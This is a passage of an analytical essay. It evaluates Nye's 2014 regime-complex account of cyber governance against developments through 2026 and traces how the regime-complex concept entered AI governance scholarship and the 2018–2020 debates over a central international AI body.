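The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The following year the General Assembly set up two bodies with much the same task. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, and the United States sponsored another small group of experts. Both reached consensus in 2021. A second open-ended group then worked for four years and, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The group's main result was an agreement to create the UN's first permanent body on the subject, the Global Mechanism.

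The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York in July 2026. Delegates discussed threats, norms, international law, help for poorer countries, and a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident. The directory is a confidence-building measure of the kind Nye had in mind. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has scheduled the mechanism's thematic groups for 7–11 December.

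The old disagreements continue in the new body. At the organizational session in March, Russia disputed how the chair had been nominated and insisted that all decisions be made by governments and by consensus, as Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports. In July it again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

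States' declared policies have developed less than the institutions have. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace. That is fewer than a fifth of the UN's members, 13 years after the government experts agreed that it applies.

Compliance is the weakest point. Russia had helped to write the 11 norms, but in the same month that the General Assembly endorsed them, it attacked Ukraine's power grid and left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. Nye correctly predicted the kind of agreement states would reach, but he did not claim that they would keep to it.

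### The core regime after the American contract

Some members of Congress opposed the end of the US government's contract with ICANN in 2016, and four US states sued to stop it. NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) notes that a federal court in Texas denied the states' request.

A wider test came in December 2025, when the UN reviewed the results of the information society summit of 2003 and 2005. Governments that wanted a larger role could have used the review to reopen the question of how the Internet should be governed. The General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, adopted on 17 December, instead states that Internet governance "must continue to be global and multi‑stakeholder in nature". The Assembly also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, after two decades of temporary mandates.

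The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, though many governments had complaints. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) records that the United States had "serious reservations" about anything that might legitimize international governance of the Internet. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, regretted that the text did not recognize their different capacities and responsibilities. The resolution repeats a 2005 promise of "enhanced cooperation", which many developing countries take to mean a larger role for governments. Nobody has settled what the phrase requires.

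The dispute from Dubai also continues. When the ITU's members met in Doha in November 2026, the proposals before them included changes to how the ITU reviews the telecommunication regulations, the treaty that divided them in 2012. The conference ended with the ITU's role in Internet governance still unclear, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

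The core regime has lasted for ten years without American supervision, as Nye expected. This counts against the realist forecast that it would break up as US control declined, but it does not show that the regime could do without the United States altogether, because ICANN is still an American organization.

### Privacy and the transatlantic trade talks

Nye thought trade negotiations might settle some of the differences over privacy, and his example was the proposed Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership between the United States and the European Union. Those talks stopped in 2016 without an agreement.

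The two sides dealt with transfers of personal data in separate arrangements. The EU's top court struck down the first in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and a third followed in 2023. Trade negotiators had more success around the Pacific, where 11 countries signed a trade agreement in 2018 that protects the flow of data across borders and requires each member to have a legal framework for protecting personal information. This is the kind of compromise Nye described, but it included neither of the parties he had in mind.

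At the UN, governments have mostly restated principles. In the December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly reaffirmed the right to privacy and called on states to keep their use of surveillance technology within human rights law. It also noted that a working group had begun to discuss rules for data more broadly.

### What Nye revised

Nye kept the idea of a regime complex in his later work, but he wrote more about why states obey norms and what to do when they break them. The nine types of restraint in his 2017 paper were these:

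| | Agreements | State practice | Norms and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ICANN | Routing practices | UN expert group |
| Several states | Budapest Convention | Like-minded groups | G20 and regional bodies |
| Two states | US–China deal on commercial spying | Mutual dependence and self-restraint | Confidence-building measures, US–Russia hotline |

The only entry under global agreements is ICANN, which is not a treaty. If the UN cybercrime convention takes effect, it will be the first treaty to belong there. In 2015, the year after Nye's paper, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to a deal on commercial spying, which the G20 then took up. This was more progress than Nye's low scores for espionage suggested.

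According to Nye, a state might accept restraint because it fears consequences that it cannot foresee, wants to protect its reputation, or faces objections from its own public. He thought the third reason was still weak, because only "narrow elites" had absorbed the new norms. The expert group had 25 members, but some 70 countries wanted to take part. Nye thought a larger group would have more legitimacy but more trouble agreeing. He suggested spreading the work instead, since "many homes may be better than one". After the group's failure, he repeated this advice in *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* (2018), and still thought that an overarching treaty would not suit the subject.

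In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022), an article in Foreign Affairs, Nye answered people who thought the norms were worthless. He conceded that Russia had broken them almost at once. But he argued that a violation weakens a norm without making it irrelevant, because other states can still use it to hold the offender to account and to find allies when they respond. He wanted the United States to combine diplomacy with deterrence. This was a change of emphasis from 2014, when he had written little about punishing those who broke the rules.

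His comparison with nuclear weapons has held up less well. He often pointed out that states took about two decades to reach their first nuclear agreements, and in 2017 he put cyberspace at about the same stage, counting from the late 1990s. The 2015 norms fit that timetable if voluntary norms count as agreements. But states had concluded a test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty within 23 years of Hiroshima, and nearly three decades into the cyber problem they have no binding agreement on cyber conflict. Nye did warn in 2017 that progress was not guaranteed and that norms could weaken if relations between states turned bitter.

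### What the account missed

A critic could accept all these results and still object that Nye described cyberspace well but did not explain how it would change. Three developments support this objection.

One is the growing control of states. Much of the change since 2014 has been in what Nye called fabric, the only one of his four measures missing from his forecast. In the Global Mechanism, only states may negotiate and decide. If a single government objects to an outside organization's accreditation, the organization stays out unless all the members agree to admit it. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that several organizations faced such objections in 2026. Some states complained that this excluded expertise, while others defended it as a way to keep politics out of the discussions. The members of the cybercrime convention are deadlocked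 over a similar question. Nye's map, with its many private groups, is a poor guide to who makes decisions in these two bodies.

Two rival UN groups began work after 2018. Nye preferred many forums, so he had little reason to worry about two of them doing the same job, but the overlap doubled the work for small delegations and risked conflicting texts.

The third is national control of networks. Nye knew about China's firewall in 2014, but thought the economic cost made most states unwilling to divide the Internet. China has since promoted the principle that states may control online content on their own territory, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes Russia, has endorsed it. Russia's "sovereign Internet" law of 2019 provided for a national domain name system that could work if the country were cut off from the global one. A state can comply fully with the rules on names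 and standards while blocking much of what its citizens try to reach, so Nye's high score for the core regime is weak evidence that the Internet is open.

Nye's defenders can reasonably reply that the two rival groups did not produce two sets of rules, and that states later merged their work. Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026) calls the result a "single-track, permanent forum". That looks like the adaptability Nye claimed for regime complexes, although it took seven years and the states involved decided that one forum was better than two.

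On national control, Nye replied in 2018 that China's principles need not conflict with protecting what he called the public core of the Internet, because the principles deal with content and the core deals with connectivity. The distinction is sound, and no state has yet left the global domain name system, but the Russian law applies to connectivity as well. In December 2025, governments called for an end to Internet shutdowns and for cooperation against fragmentation, which suggests that they see both as present dangers.

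The defense is weakest on state control, because Nye had a measure for it and made no forecast. His general claims were also cautious enough to survive very different events. Both the split of 2018 and the merger of 2025 are compatible with a regime complex that evolves, so neither tests the idea much. The forecasts about crime, war and privacy took more risk:

| Nye's view in 2014 | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
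|---|---|---|
| No single regime any time soon | None exists | Correct |
| The regime complex will evolve, with much fragmentation | It has, with more UN bodies and more state control | Correct, but broad |
| Issues will develop at different rates | Crime and war have moved further than privacy or content | Correct, but hard to get wrong |
| Crime is ripe for agreement | UN convention has 96 signatories but 3 of 40 ratifications; Budapest Convention has grown from 42 parties to 82 | Mostly correct |
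| War may see norms and confidence-building, not arms control | 11 voluntary norms, a contact directory and a permanent forum; no treaty | Correct on form; compliance poor |
| Privacy may see compromises in trade talks | Transatlantic talks failed; a Pacific agreement includes some | Mostly wrong |
| Like-minded states may lead and others follow | Budapest Convention has spread well beyond Europe; its newest protocol has 4 parties | Partly correct |
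| The core regime can survive looser US control | It has worked without the US contract since 2016 | Correct so far |

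## How did the idea reach AI governance, and how much of it came from cyberspace?

Writers on AI governance took the theory of regime complexes mainly from studies of environmental treaties and general work on international institutions. They used cyberspace first as an example and later as a warning. This section covers three papers that applied the idea to AI between 2020 and 2024. Two cite Nye's 2014 paper, but none uses it to define a regime complex.

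Organizations and expert panels that dealt with the Internet also took up AI early, and some writers treated AI from the start as another part of digital governance. This influence from cyberspace is harder to see in footnotes.

### Where the definitions came from

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask whether governments should place AI under one international organization or leave it to many. They use Orsini, Morin and Young's strict definition of a regime complex, which requires at least three regimes and some potential for trouble between them. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules, a definition taken from a 2009 article by Frank Biermann and three colleagues in *Global Environmental Politics*.

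The paper's references omit the works that created and spread the concept: Raustiala and Victor's study of plant genes, Keohane and Victor's article on climate, and Alter and Meunier's symposium essay. The theory therefore reached the paper secondhand, through an article that had already tightened the definition.

The choice of sources made a difference on at least one point of theory. Keohane and Victor thought that uncertainty leads governments to prefer narrow arrangements they can revise, and Nye relied on their view when he defended loose links in cyberspace. But Cihon and colleagues write that uncertainty about a technology, and about what states want from it, has been associated with somewhat more centralization. They cite a 2001 study by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal of why states design international institutions as they do. Each claim may hold for different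 cases, but because AI is so uncertain, it matters which one a reader meets first.

Most of the historical evidence in the 2020 paper comes from the environment and trade. The Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the WTO all appear in it, several more than once. At least six of the works it cites are about environmental governance, compared with three about the Internet or cyber conflict. Kemp had also published a study of the Paris Agreement in 2017.

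Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) draw on older sources in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for political scientists and philosophers. They describe AI governance as a regime complex, a set of diverse and partly overlapping arrangements with no clearly defined central institution or hierarchy. They quote Alter and Meunier's phrase for it, a "larger web of international rules and regimes", and also cite Keohane and Victor. They take from Raustiala and Victor a list of things to look for in AI: old rules that shape new ones, governments that choose the venue most favorable to them, and rules that conflict because negotiators wrote them in parallel.

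Tallberg and colleagues also cite earlier work on AI, including a companion article that Cihon, Maas and Kemp published later in 2020, as evidence that AI governance is a regime complex. They call Maas's 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen a "pioneering effort" to study it as one. They cite Lewin Schmitt, who had mapped the field in 2021, for its high degree of fragmentation. Schmitt's title is a little more hopeful, and describes "a nascent regime in a fragmented landscape". There was some reason at the time to expect a single regime, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted principles on AI in 2019 and the G20 had endorsed them the same year.

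The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, uses a third definition. It describes a regime complex as "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements" that involve different actors, functions and principles and make cooperation easier. The definition comes from Alter and Raustiala's 2018 review. The paper came out of a policy debate that began in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

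The Carnegie Endowment wrote that few analysts had explicitly described future AI governance as a regime complex. Cihon and colleagues had done so four years earlier, and Tallberg and colleagues had also done so, in an article the Carnegie paper cites. The remark suggests that the idea may have reached Washington's policy debate from international relations theory rather than through the earlier papers on AI.

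The three papers therefore don't all mean the same thing by "regime complex". Orsini and her co-authors don't require a regime complex to be nonhierarchical, so Cihon and colleagues can write of "a centralised regime complex for AI" without contradicting themselves. The Carnegie Endowment describes regime complexes as nonhierarchical, with no institution in authority over the others, which makes a centralized regime complex nearly a contradiction in terms.

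### What the AI writers did with cyberspace

In their 2020 paper, Cihon and colleagues use cyberspace to illustrate the trouble that follows when nobody is in charge. Their main example is hydrofluorocarbons, gases whose use the Montreal Protocol encouraged because they spare the ozone layer, although they are also powerful greenhouse gases. States took decades to correct the contradiction. Cihon and colleagues then turn to the Internet, writing that "the internet governance regime complex is diffuse", and cite Nye for the statement that many venues and norms govern technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare.

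Their more critical point is that the Internet Governance Forum has no mandate to consolidate even principles, let alone negotiate agreements. For this they cite a 2007 article by Milton Mueller, John Mathiason and Hans Klein. Nye does not make this complaint, and his paper includes the forum only as a label on the map. Because the criticism appears next to the sentence citing Nye, a quick reader could easily mistake him for a critic of the Internet's loose arrangements, which he defended.

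Cihon and colleagues illustrate a lack of order with a list of subjects spread over many venues, and they put technical standards first. Several private bodies do write those standards, but Nye found that they belonged to the core regime and used them as his example of order in cyberspace.

The 2020 paper also discusses cyberspace without referring to Nye. Cihon and colleagues note that states with a technological lead have mostly opposed a convention on cyberwarfare, and they cite a 2018 article in which Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argued for one. They include cyberattacks and cybercrime that use AI among the problems an AI institution might have to handle. They also suspect that leading AI companies choose their forums, since several sent people to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum.

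Tallberg and colleagues do much less with it. They name the Internet once as a decentralized field, along with the environment and genetic resources, and contrast all three with trade. For this they cite Raustiala and Victor, who studied plant genes. Their text never mentions Nye. He is also missing from their reference list, but that alone would prove little, because the list also omits Raustiala and Victor, whom the text cites three times.

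These political scientists mostly turn to nuclear weapons for lessons from an earlier technology. They discuss Maas's argument that institutions could slow the spread of military AI, as they did with nuclear weapons. They also discuss Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any similar plan for AI would have to overcome mistrust and the fear that other states will exploit an agreement.

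The Carnegie Endowment paper gives cyberspace a larger role. It uses the history of Internet governance to explain why some fragmentation of AI governance is inevitable. The United States left the Internet largely to companies, the European Union regulated it to protect rights such as privacy, and China put it under state control. The paper takes this three-way division from *Digital Empires* (2023) by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. It finds similar divisions in how the three regulate AI at home and predicts that these will spread to international institutions. It also mentions increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of the ITU.

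Later in the text, the Carnegie Endowment lists subjects that already have regime complexes, including climate change, global health and cyberspace. But it calls cyberspace a "cautionary tale", in which quarrels between the major powers led to "extreme fragmentation". The accompanying note cites Keohane and Victor on climate, a Council on Foreign Relations report on health, and Nye on cyberspace.

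Nye's paper supports the Carnegie paper's statement that cyberspace has a regime complex, but not its warning. Nye wrote that this way of looking at cyberspace "helps to relieve some of the fears of extreme balkanization", meaning the breakup of the Internet into national networks. The Carnegie paper therefore cites him in a sentence that concludes nearly the reverse. It does not misquote him, because it does not attribute the warning to him.

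The Carnegie paper uses climate as its positive model. It gives cyberspace only half a sentence at this point, but devotes a full paragraph to the parts of the climate regime complex, from the UN convention and the scientific panel to development banks, a network of cities and a coalition of financial firms.

| Paper | Source of the definition | Main use of cyberspace | Is Nye cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
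| Cihon and colleagues, 2020 | Orsini, Morin and Young | Example of diffuse governance | Yes, for the many venues and norms |
| Tallberg and colleagues, 2023 | Alter and Meunier; Keohane and Victor | One of three decentralized fields | No |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | Alter and Raustiala | Source of national divisions; warning about great-power discord | Yes, in the note on existing regime complexes |

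### Earlier and more direct routes

The term was available to writers on AI well before 2020. Raymond (2016), in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, used the phrase "cyber-regime complex" as if readers of a military strategy journal would know it. In 2014, Nye had cited an earlier article by Raymond, so the two were part of the same scholarly discussion. If the idea had passed directly from cyber scholars to AI scholars, we would expect to see signs of that in the late 2010s.

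*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presented AI governance as a new field of study. Dafoe, who wrote a first draft in July 2017, identified four sources of catastrophic risk: totalitarian rule strengthened by AI, war between great powers, AI systems that do not share human values, and the gradual loss of what people value as they compete with one another. All four spread harm across borders and generations. Dafoe thought that building the right institutions might be close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them.

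An agenda like this needs a theory of international institutions, and the acknowledgments suggest where its readers might find one. Dafoe thanks Maas, who later co-wrote the 2020 paper, and Snidal, whose work on the design of institutions that paper cites. Cihon and Maas both gave the Oxford institute as an affiliation in 2020. These personal connections don't prove that anyone passed on the idea of a regime complex, but they point toward general international relations theory rather than cyber policy. Dafoe's introduction compares the possible scale of AI's effects to that of the nuclear, industrial and agricultural revolutions.

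Organizations provided a more direct link with the Internet. The ITU, where governments had disagreed sharply over the Internet in 2012, began co-organizing a yearly summit called AI for Good in 2017. The following year, an ITU series for regulators in developing countries covered AI governance alongside cybersecurity and the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices with a network connection). The series also included a warning that "AI" is not one thing. Keohane and Victor had made much the same point about climate change, but others could easily have reached it independently.

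Also in 2018, the UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to consider the Internet, AI and other digital technologies together. In 2019, a year before their paper, Cihon, Maas and Kemp were among seven people who sent the panel a proposal on AI governance. Cihon and colleagues later described it as a call for specialized, centralized agencies to coordinate policy, which is very different from the loose links Nye argued for.

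In about 2020, the Global Solutions Initiative, which publishes policy advice for the G20, proposed a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. The committee would have to "counter the fragmentation of today's digital regime complex". This is the clearest case of the term "regime complex" covering AI and digital governance together, with AI as a new subject within a complex that already exists. Cihon and colleagues instead treat AI as a field with its own regime complex, and the Internet as a separate field to learn from.

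The wording of the G20 proposal resembles that of the cyber scholars and may come from them, since Nye and Raymond had made such phrases familiar. But by 2020 "regime complex" was a common term in international relations, and anyone could have added "digital" to it without drawing on their work. The proposal is still the best reason to think that the idea did not reach AI governance only through environmental scholarship.

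The Internet has also served as a historical comparison for AI. RAND, an American research organization, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It drew lessons about the importance of norms, the different difficulties of governing physical and non-physical things, and the value of partnerships between governments and companies. These lessons do not depend on the theory of regime complexes, which could itself be used with examples only from climate policy. The comparison and the theory often appear together in writing on AI, but they have different histories.

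### How the meaning changed

Nye took from Keohane and Victor a spectrum that runs from a single institution to complete fragmentation, with regime complexes in between. He allowed that a regime complex contains a good deal of fragmentation, but distinguished it from complete fragmentation, which has no identifiable core and no links among its parts. Cyberspace had a core and links among its parts.

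Writers on AI kept the spectrum but changed the meaning of "regime complex". Cihon and colleagues describe a range from fragmentation to centralization, and use "regime complex" for the whole set of institutions, wherever it falls on that range. They can therefore speak of a centralized regime complex in one passage and a decentralized one in another. Near the end of the paper, they recommend monitoring the AI regime complex and monitoring the results of fragmentation, and they mean the same exercise by both.

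Later writers brought the terms "regime complex" and "fragmentation" closer together. Tallberg and colleagues contrast a regime complex with "a single, discrete regime", which leaves two categories where Keohane and Victor had a range. The Carnegie Endowment refers to "the fragmented nature of regime complexes" and traces gaps, duplication and incoherence to it. The Carnegie paper thus treats fragmentation as a property of all regime complexes, although it was once the condition that a regime complex avoided.

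The two are still not exact synonyms. Cihon and colleagues define them separately, and say they want to avoid the praise or blame implied by words such as "fragmentation" and "decentralisation". The Carnegie paper treats a regime complex as something governments can improve by agreeing on shared principles from the outset. It also argues that the arrangement suits AI in several ways. It is fairly hopeful about regime complexes in general but gloomy about the one in cyberspace.

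None of the three papers mentions Nye's core regime, for names and standards, when describing cyberspace. Cyberspace is described as "diffuse" in the first, decentralized in the second and extremely fragmented in the third. Without the core, it looks much closer to the disorderly end of the spectrum than it did in Nye's 2014 account. The omission also removes a question that would be useful for AI, which is whether some part of the subject could support a strict common regime even if the rest could not.

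The tone also shifted from reassurance to caution, first among cyber scholars and then further among writers on AI. Nye thought fears of a crisis were overstated, but he reported a general loss of trust and expected fragmentation to last. Two years later, Raymond was more worried. He wrote that nothing guaranteed that the cyber-regime complex would develop in a way that kept the Internet stable and its networks compatible. As a hedge against disruption, he proposed a "responsibility to troubleshoot".

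Contested multilateralism is Morse and Keohane's term for challenging one institution by using or building another. Its treatment shows the same change on a smaller scale. Nye mentions it neutrally, as the process by which states and others try to shape norms. The Carnegie Endowment warns that it can be "corrosive" to wider cooperation, especially between rivals such as the United States and China.

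Part of the explanation is that the writers had different purposes. Nye was answering people alarmed by the Dubai conference, and he compared the existing arrangements with a single treaty that he thought nobody could get. Writers on AI were considering institutions that governments had barely begun to build, so a central body still seemed like an option, and they warned that not having one might be a mistake. The strict definition in the 2020 paper encourages this wariness, because it counts institutions as a regime complex only if they interact in potentially problematic ways.

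Events such as Russia's attack on Ukraine's power grid and the creation of two rival UN groups on cyber security also gave some grounds for a darker view. But "extreme fragmentation" was too strong even in March 2024, when ICANN's system was working without its US government contract and both UN groups had already reached consensus. The UN's cybercrime convention and permanent forum on cyber security, which came after the Carnegie paper, make the phrase even harder to defend. The warning fits national control of online content much better than it fits domain names, standards or cybercrime.

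### Did Nye's paper influence the AI debate?

There is good evidence that writers on AI governance cited Nye, but only weak evidence that he influenced them. A citation shows that a writer used a work, not that the writer's own work would have been different without it. Similar ideas don't prove influence either, because two writers can arrive at them separately or by reading the same third author.

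The definitions in all three papers would be the same if Nye had not written his 2014 paper. Cihon and colleagues would need another reference for the many venues of cyber governance, and the Carnegie Endowment would need another for the existence of a regime complex in cyberspace, but both could keep all their arguments.

Nye's own contributions did not travel either. Cihon and colleagues do not use his four measures and propose a different set for AI. They would track conflict among the institutions' rules, coordination between the institutions, and whether the regime complex fills gaps without being told to. Tallberg and colleagues suggest five dimensions:

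- whether a rule covers many uses of AI or one
- how centralized the arrangements are
- whether the rules are binding law or softer guidance
- whether public or private bodies make them
- whether they apply to military or civilian uses

The fourth of these is close to what Nye called fabric, but the article takes its dimensions from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal and from recent legal scholarship.

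Some of the arguments resemble Nye's. The Carnegie Endowment favors a decentralized approach to AI partly because governments can choose different members for different tasks and make progress without a treaty. Nye had made similar points about clubs of like-minded states and the flexibility of loose arrangements. Cihon and colleagues also consider the case for small groups and experimentation, but they support it with climate policy and Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance.

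These resemblances most likely come from a common source. Nye took his argument about flexibility from Keohane and Victor's article on climate, and he thanks Keohane for comments on his paper. The Carnegie Endowment cites the same article. It is less likely that writers on the two subjects developed the idea entirely independently, because they had learned from the same group of political scientists.

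Nye's paper could still have influenced work on AI governance without being cited. Nye was one of the best-known scholars in the discipline, and his paper had shown that the governance of a digital technology could be described as a regime complex. That may have made it easier for others to describe AI governance the same way, even if they took their definitions from elsewhere. Three papers are also a small sample, and the G20 proposal shows that some people came to AI from digital policy.

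Both citations of Nye are to his 2014 paper on cyberspace. He may have applied the idea to AI before his death in 2025, but the definitions in these papers do not depend on that. In his later work on cyberspace, he encouraged comparison between technologies. In 2022 he wrote in Foreign Affairs that the record of norms in other areas should dispel the notion that "this issue and this time are different". He was referring to cyber conflict, which he still argued norms could restrain. Two years later, the Carnegie Endowment used cyberspace as a warning.

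## What were the arguments in 2020 for and against one central AI body?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon and colleagues argued that a central body for AI would probably have more influence than many scattered ones and cost less to take part in. But they also argued that it would be slow to set up, hard to reform, and unlikely to combine strict rules with a wide membership. They took neither side, because they thought the result would depend on how governments designed the body. Several people had already proposed central or coordinating bodies for AI, but Cihon and colleagues thought nobody had yet asked what the history of other international institutions suggested about the choice.

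### The proposals of 2018 and 2019

Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. They revised the proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They feared that governments would each write their own rules for a technology whose effects cross borders, and would then find those rules politically difficult to withdraw. An international organization could bring governments together before that happened.

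Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggested that the organization start by issuing recommendations and standards instead of acting as a powerful regulator. They distinguished "hard" law, which is binding and precise and can be interpreted by a third party such as a court, from "soft" law, which is weaker in at least one of these respects. Hard law makes promises more credible, while soft law is quicker to agree and easier to change. Some features of AI called for hard law, since violations would be difficult to detect and states would be tempted to cheat. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought soft law was a better starting point because states knew little about what was coming, disagreed about what they wanted, and would not readily share information about military uses. The organization might adopt harder law later, as the GATT had done when it became the WTO.

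By 2020 the OECD, UNESCO and others had begun work on AI, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought one of them might become the central body. If one did, they wrote, adding another institution would be counterproductive.

Kemp, Cihon and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposal for International AI Governance*, asked for more in their submission to the UN's panel on digital cooperation. They wanted a "dedicated, legitimate and well-resourced regime" under the UN. It might be a specialized agency like the World Health Organization (WHO), or a smaller body reporting to the General Assembly. Kemp and colleagues suggested three parts for it:

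- a coordinator for existing rules on AI, which would also promote treaties on neglected subjects
- an intergovernmental panel to measure and forecast the progress of AI, with a full assessment every three years
- a UN research organization, paid for by governments, to build AI in the public interest

Groups other than governments would have votes, as employers and workers do in the International Labour Organization (ILO).

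Canada and France were meanwhile trying to create an expert panel on AI, modeled on the UN's climate science panel. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, they announced it in 2018 and hoped to establish it through the G7 group of large economies. Six of the seven members agreed, but the United States did not. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* reports that the United States objected that too much attention to regulation would hold back American innovation.

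According to a background note from the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel's purpose was to share research results and best practices and to bring international AI initiatives together. It would not regulate anything. At their 2019 summit in Biarritz, the G7 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" of doing this. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) reprints the commitment, which closely follows the panel's proposed mandate but does not mention the panel. Talks on creating the panel moved to the OECD.

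Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, thought that no single institution could govern all of AI, but that the many already involved needed the equivalent of an orchestra conductor. They proposed "governance coordinating committees", one of them global, to collect information on every initiative, point out gaps and overlaps, warn of new problems, and bring the parties together. The committees would not take over anyone's authority, because institutions that feared losing theirs would stay away.

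Wallach and Marchant preferred soft law, and much of their paper deals with ways to enforce it indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their own public commitments. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a code of conduct, and journals and funders can turn away researchers who do. Wallach later took the idea to the G20. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Jelinek and Kerimi, is the proposal to counter the fragmentation of the "digital regime complex".

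In its early years, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organization would have done much the same work as Wallach and Marchant's global committee. Both would have held discussions and issued nonbinding guidance. The main difference was that governments would have run the organization and could later have given it binding powers.

### Six considerations

Cihon and colleagues treat centralization as a matter of degree, with trade near the centralized end and the environment much closer to the decentralized end. They leave open what a central AI body would cover. It might deal only with dangerous uses such as autonomous weapons, or with the computing hardware that AI depends on.

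Some people object that AI is too varied to be one subject. Cihon and colleagues reply that energy and the environment are also hard to define, yet countries have ministries for both. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government can settle a dispute between two ministries over which of them is responsible for an issue, but international organizations have no government above them to do this.

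They then compare central and scattered arrangements on six considerations:

| Consideration | Effect on the case for a central body | The paper's example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | A strong body could act early on forecasts of AI progress |
| Efficiency and participation | For | Civil society could afford to attend and act as a check on companies |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | AI may change faster than the body's mandate |
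| Breadth against depth | Against | The most powerful states have resisted rules on military AI |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Several groups deal with military AI, which may speed up progress or split it |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Many initiatives coordinate loosely, perhaps too slowly |

### Power and cost

Cihon and colleagues expect a central institution to have more influence over states and rival organizations because authority is not spread among many bodies. Their main example is the WTO. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with its rules, an effect scholars call "chilling". The UN Environment Programme has no such power, because no treaty body has to defer to it when environmental agreements overlap. This has led to turf wars and contradictory policies, such as the Montreal Protocol's long encouragement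 of hydrofluorocarbons. States addressed that contradiction in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which Cihon and colleagues date to 2015.

In their 2019 submission, the same three authors proposed the UN Environment Programme as a model for an AI coordinator because it had helped states agree on new treaties. In their 2020 paper, they used it to show what happens when a coordinator lacks authority. The two uses are compatible, but the second makes the 2019 proposal look weaker.

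The chilling effect also has a drawback, because it led environmental negotiators to give up trade restrictions, one of the few ways a treaty can put pressure on states outside it. A powerful AI body created mainly to promote the technology could discourage safety rules elsewhere in the same way. The Protocol's own members corrected the hydrofluorocarbon problem without any higher authority. An umbrella body might have done it sooner, but there is no way to tell from this case.

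It is also unclear where an AI body would get power like the WTO's. States obey trade rules largely because they want access to one another's markets. Cihon and colleagues note that computing power and data affect almost every use of AI, and that a few suppliers control much of the computing power. An institution that could grant or refuse access to that computing power would have real leverage, but the states where the suppliers are based would first have to agree. Near the end of the paper, they concede that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American support and may simply have put American power into institutional form.

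The argument about cost applies better to AI. States have made hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and secretariats, and lawyers call the result "treaty congestion". It burdens rich governments and can shut out poor ones. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem beginning in AI, where meetings took place all over the world and every organization needed scarce experts in machine learning. Companies could afford to attend, but if civil society groups could not, companies would meet less opposition and could shape the rules more easily.

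The number of international meetings on AI has since grown. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a G7 summit with AI executives, the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance, and the International Telecommunication Union's AI summit, all within about six weeks. The UN dialogue was meant to bring every state together, but it added a meeting without replacing any. A central body saves money only if other institutions close or hand over their work, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith had this in mind when they warned against creating another institution.

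### Slow to build and hard to change

Cihon and colleagues conclude that large, ambitious negotiations are slow. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and waited another eight for it to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 percent. Cihon and colleagues also conclude that AI might change too quickly for such negotiations. Whoever moved first could then establish practices that everyone else had to accept.

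The tariff comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of countries negotiating. The Uruguay Round also produced TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property, and created the WTO itself, so its negotiators had far more to settle than the negotiators in 1947. Kyoto's eight-year wait was for ratification, which delays narrow treaties as well as broad ones. The UN cybercrime convention, for example, covers a single subject and is still far short of the ratifications it needs.

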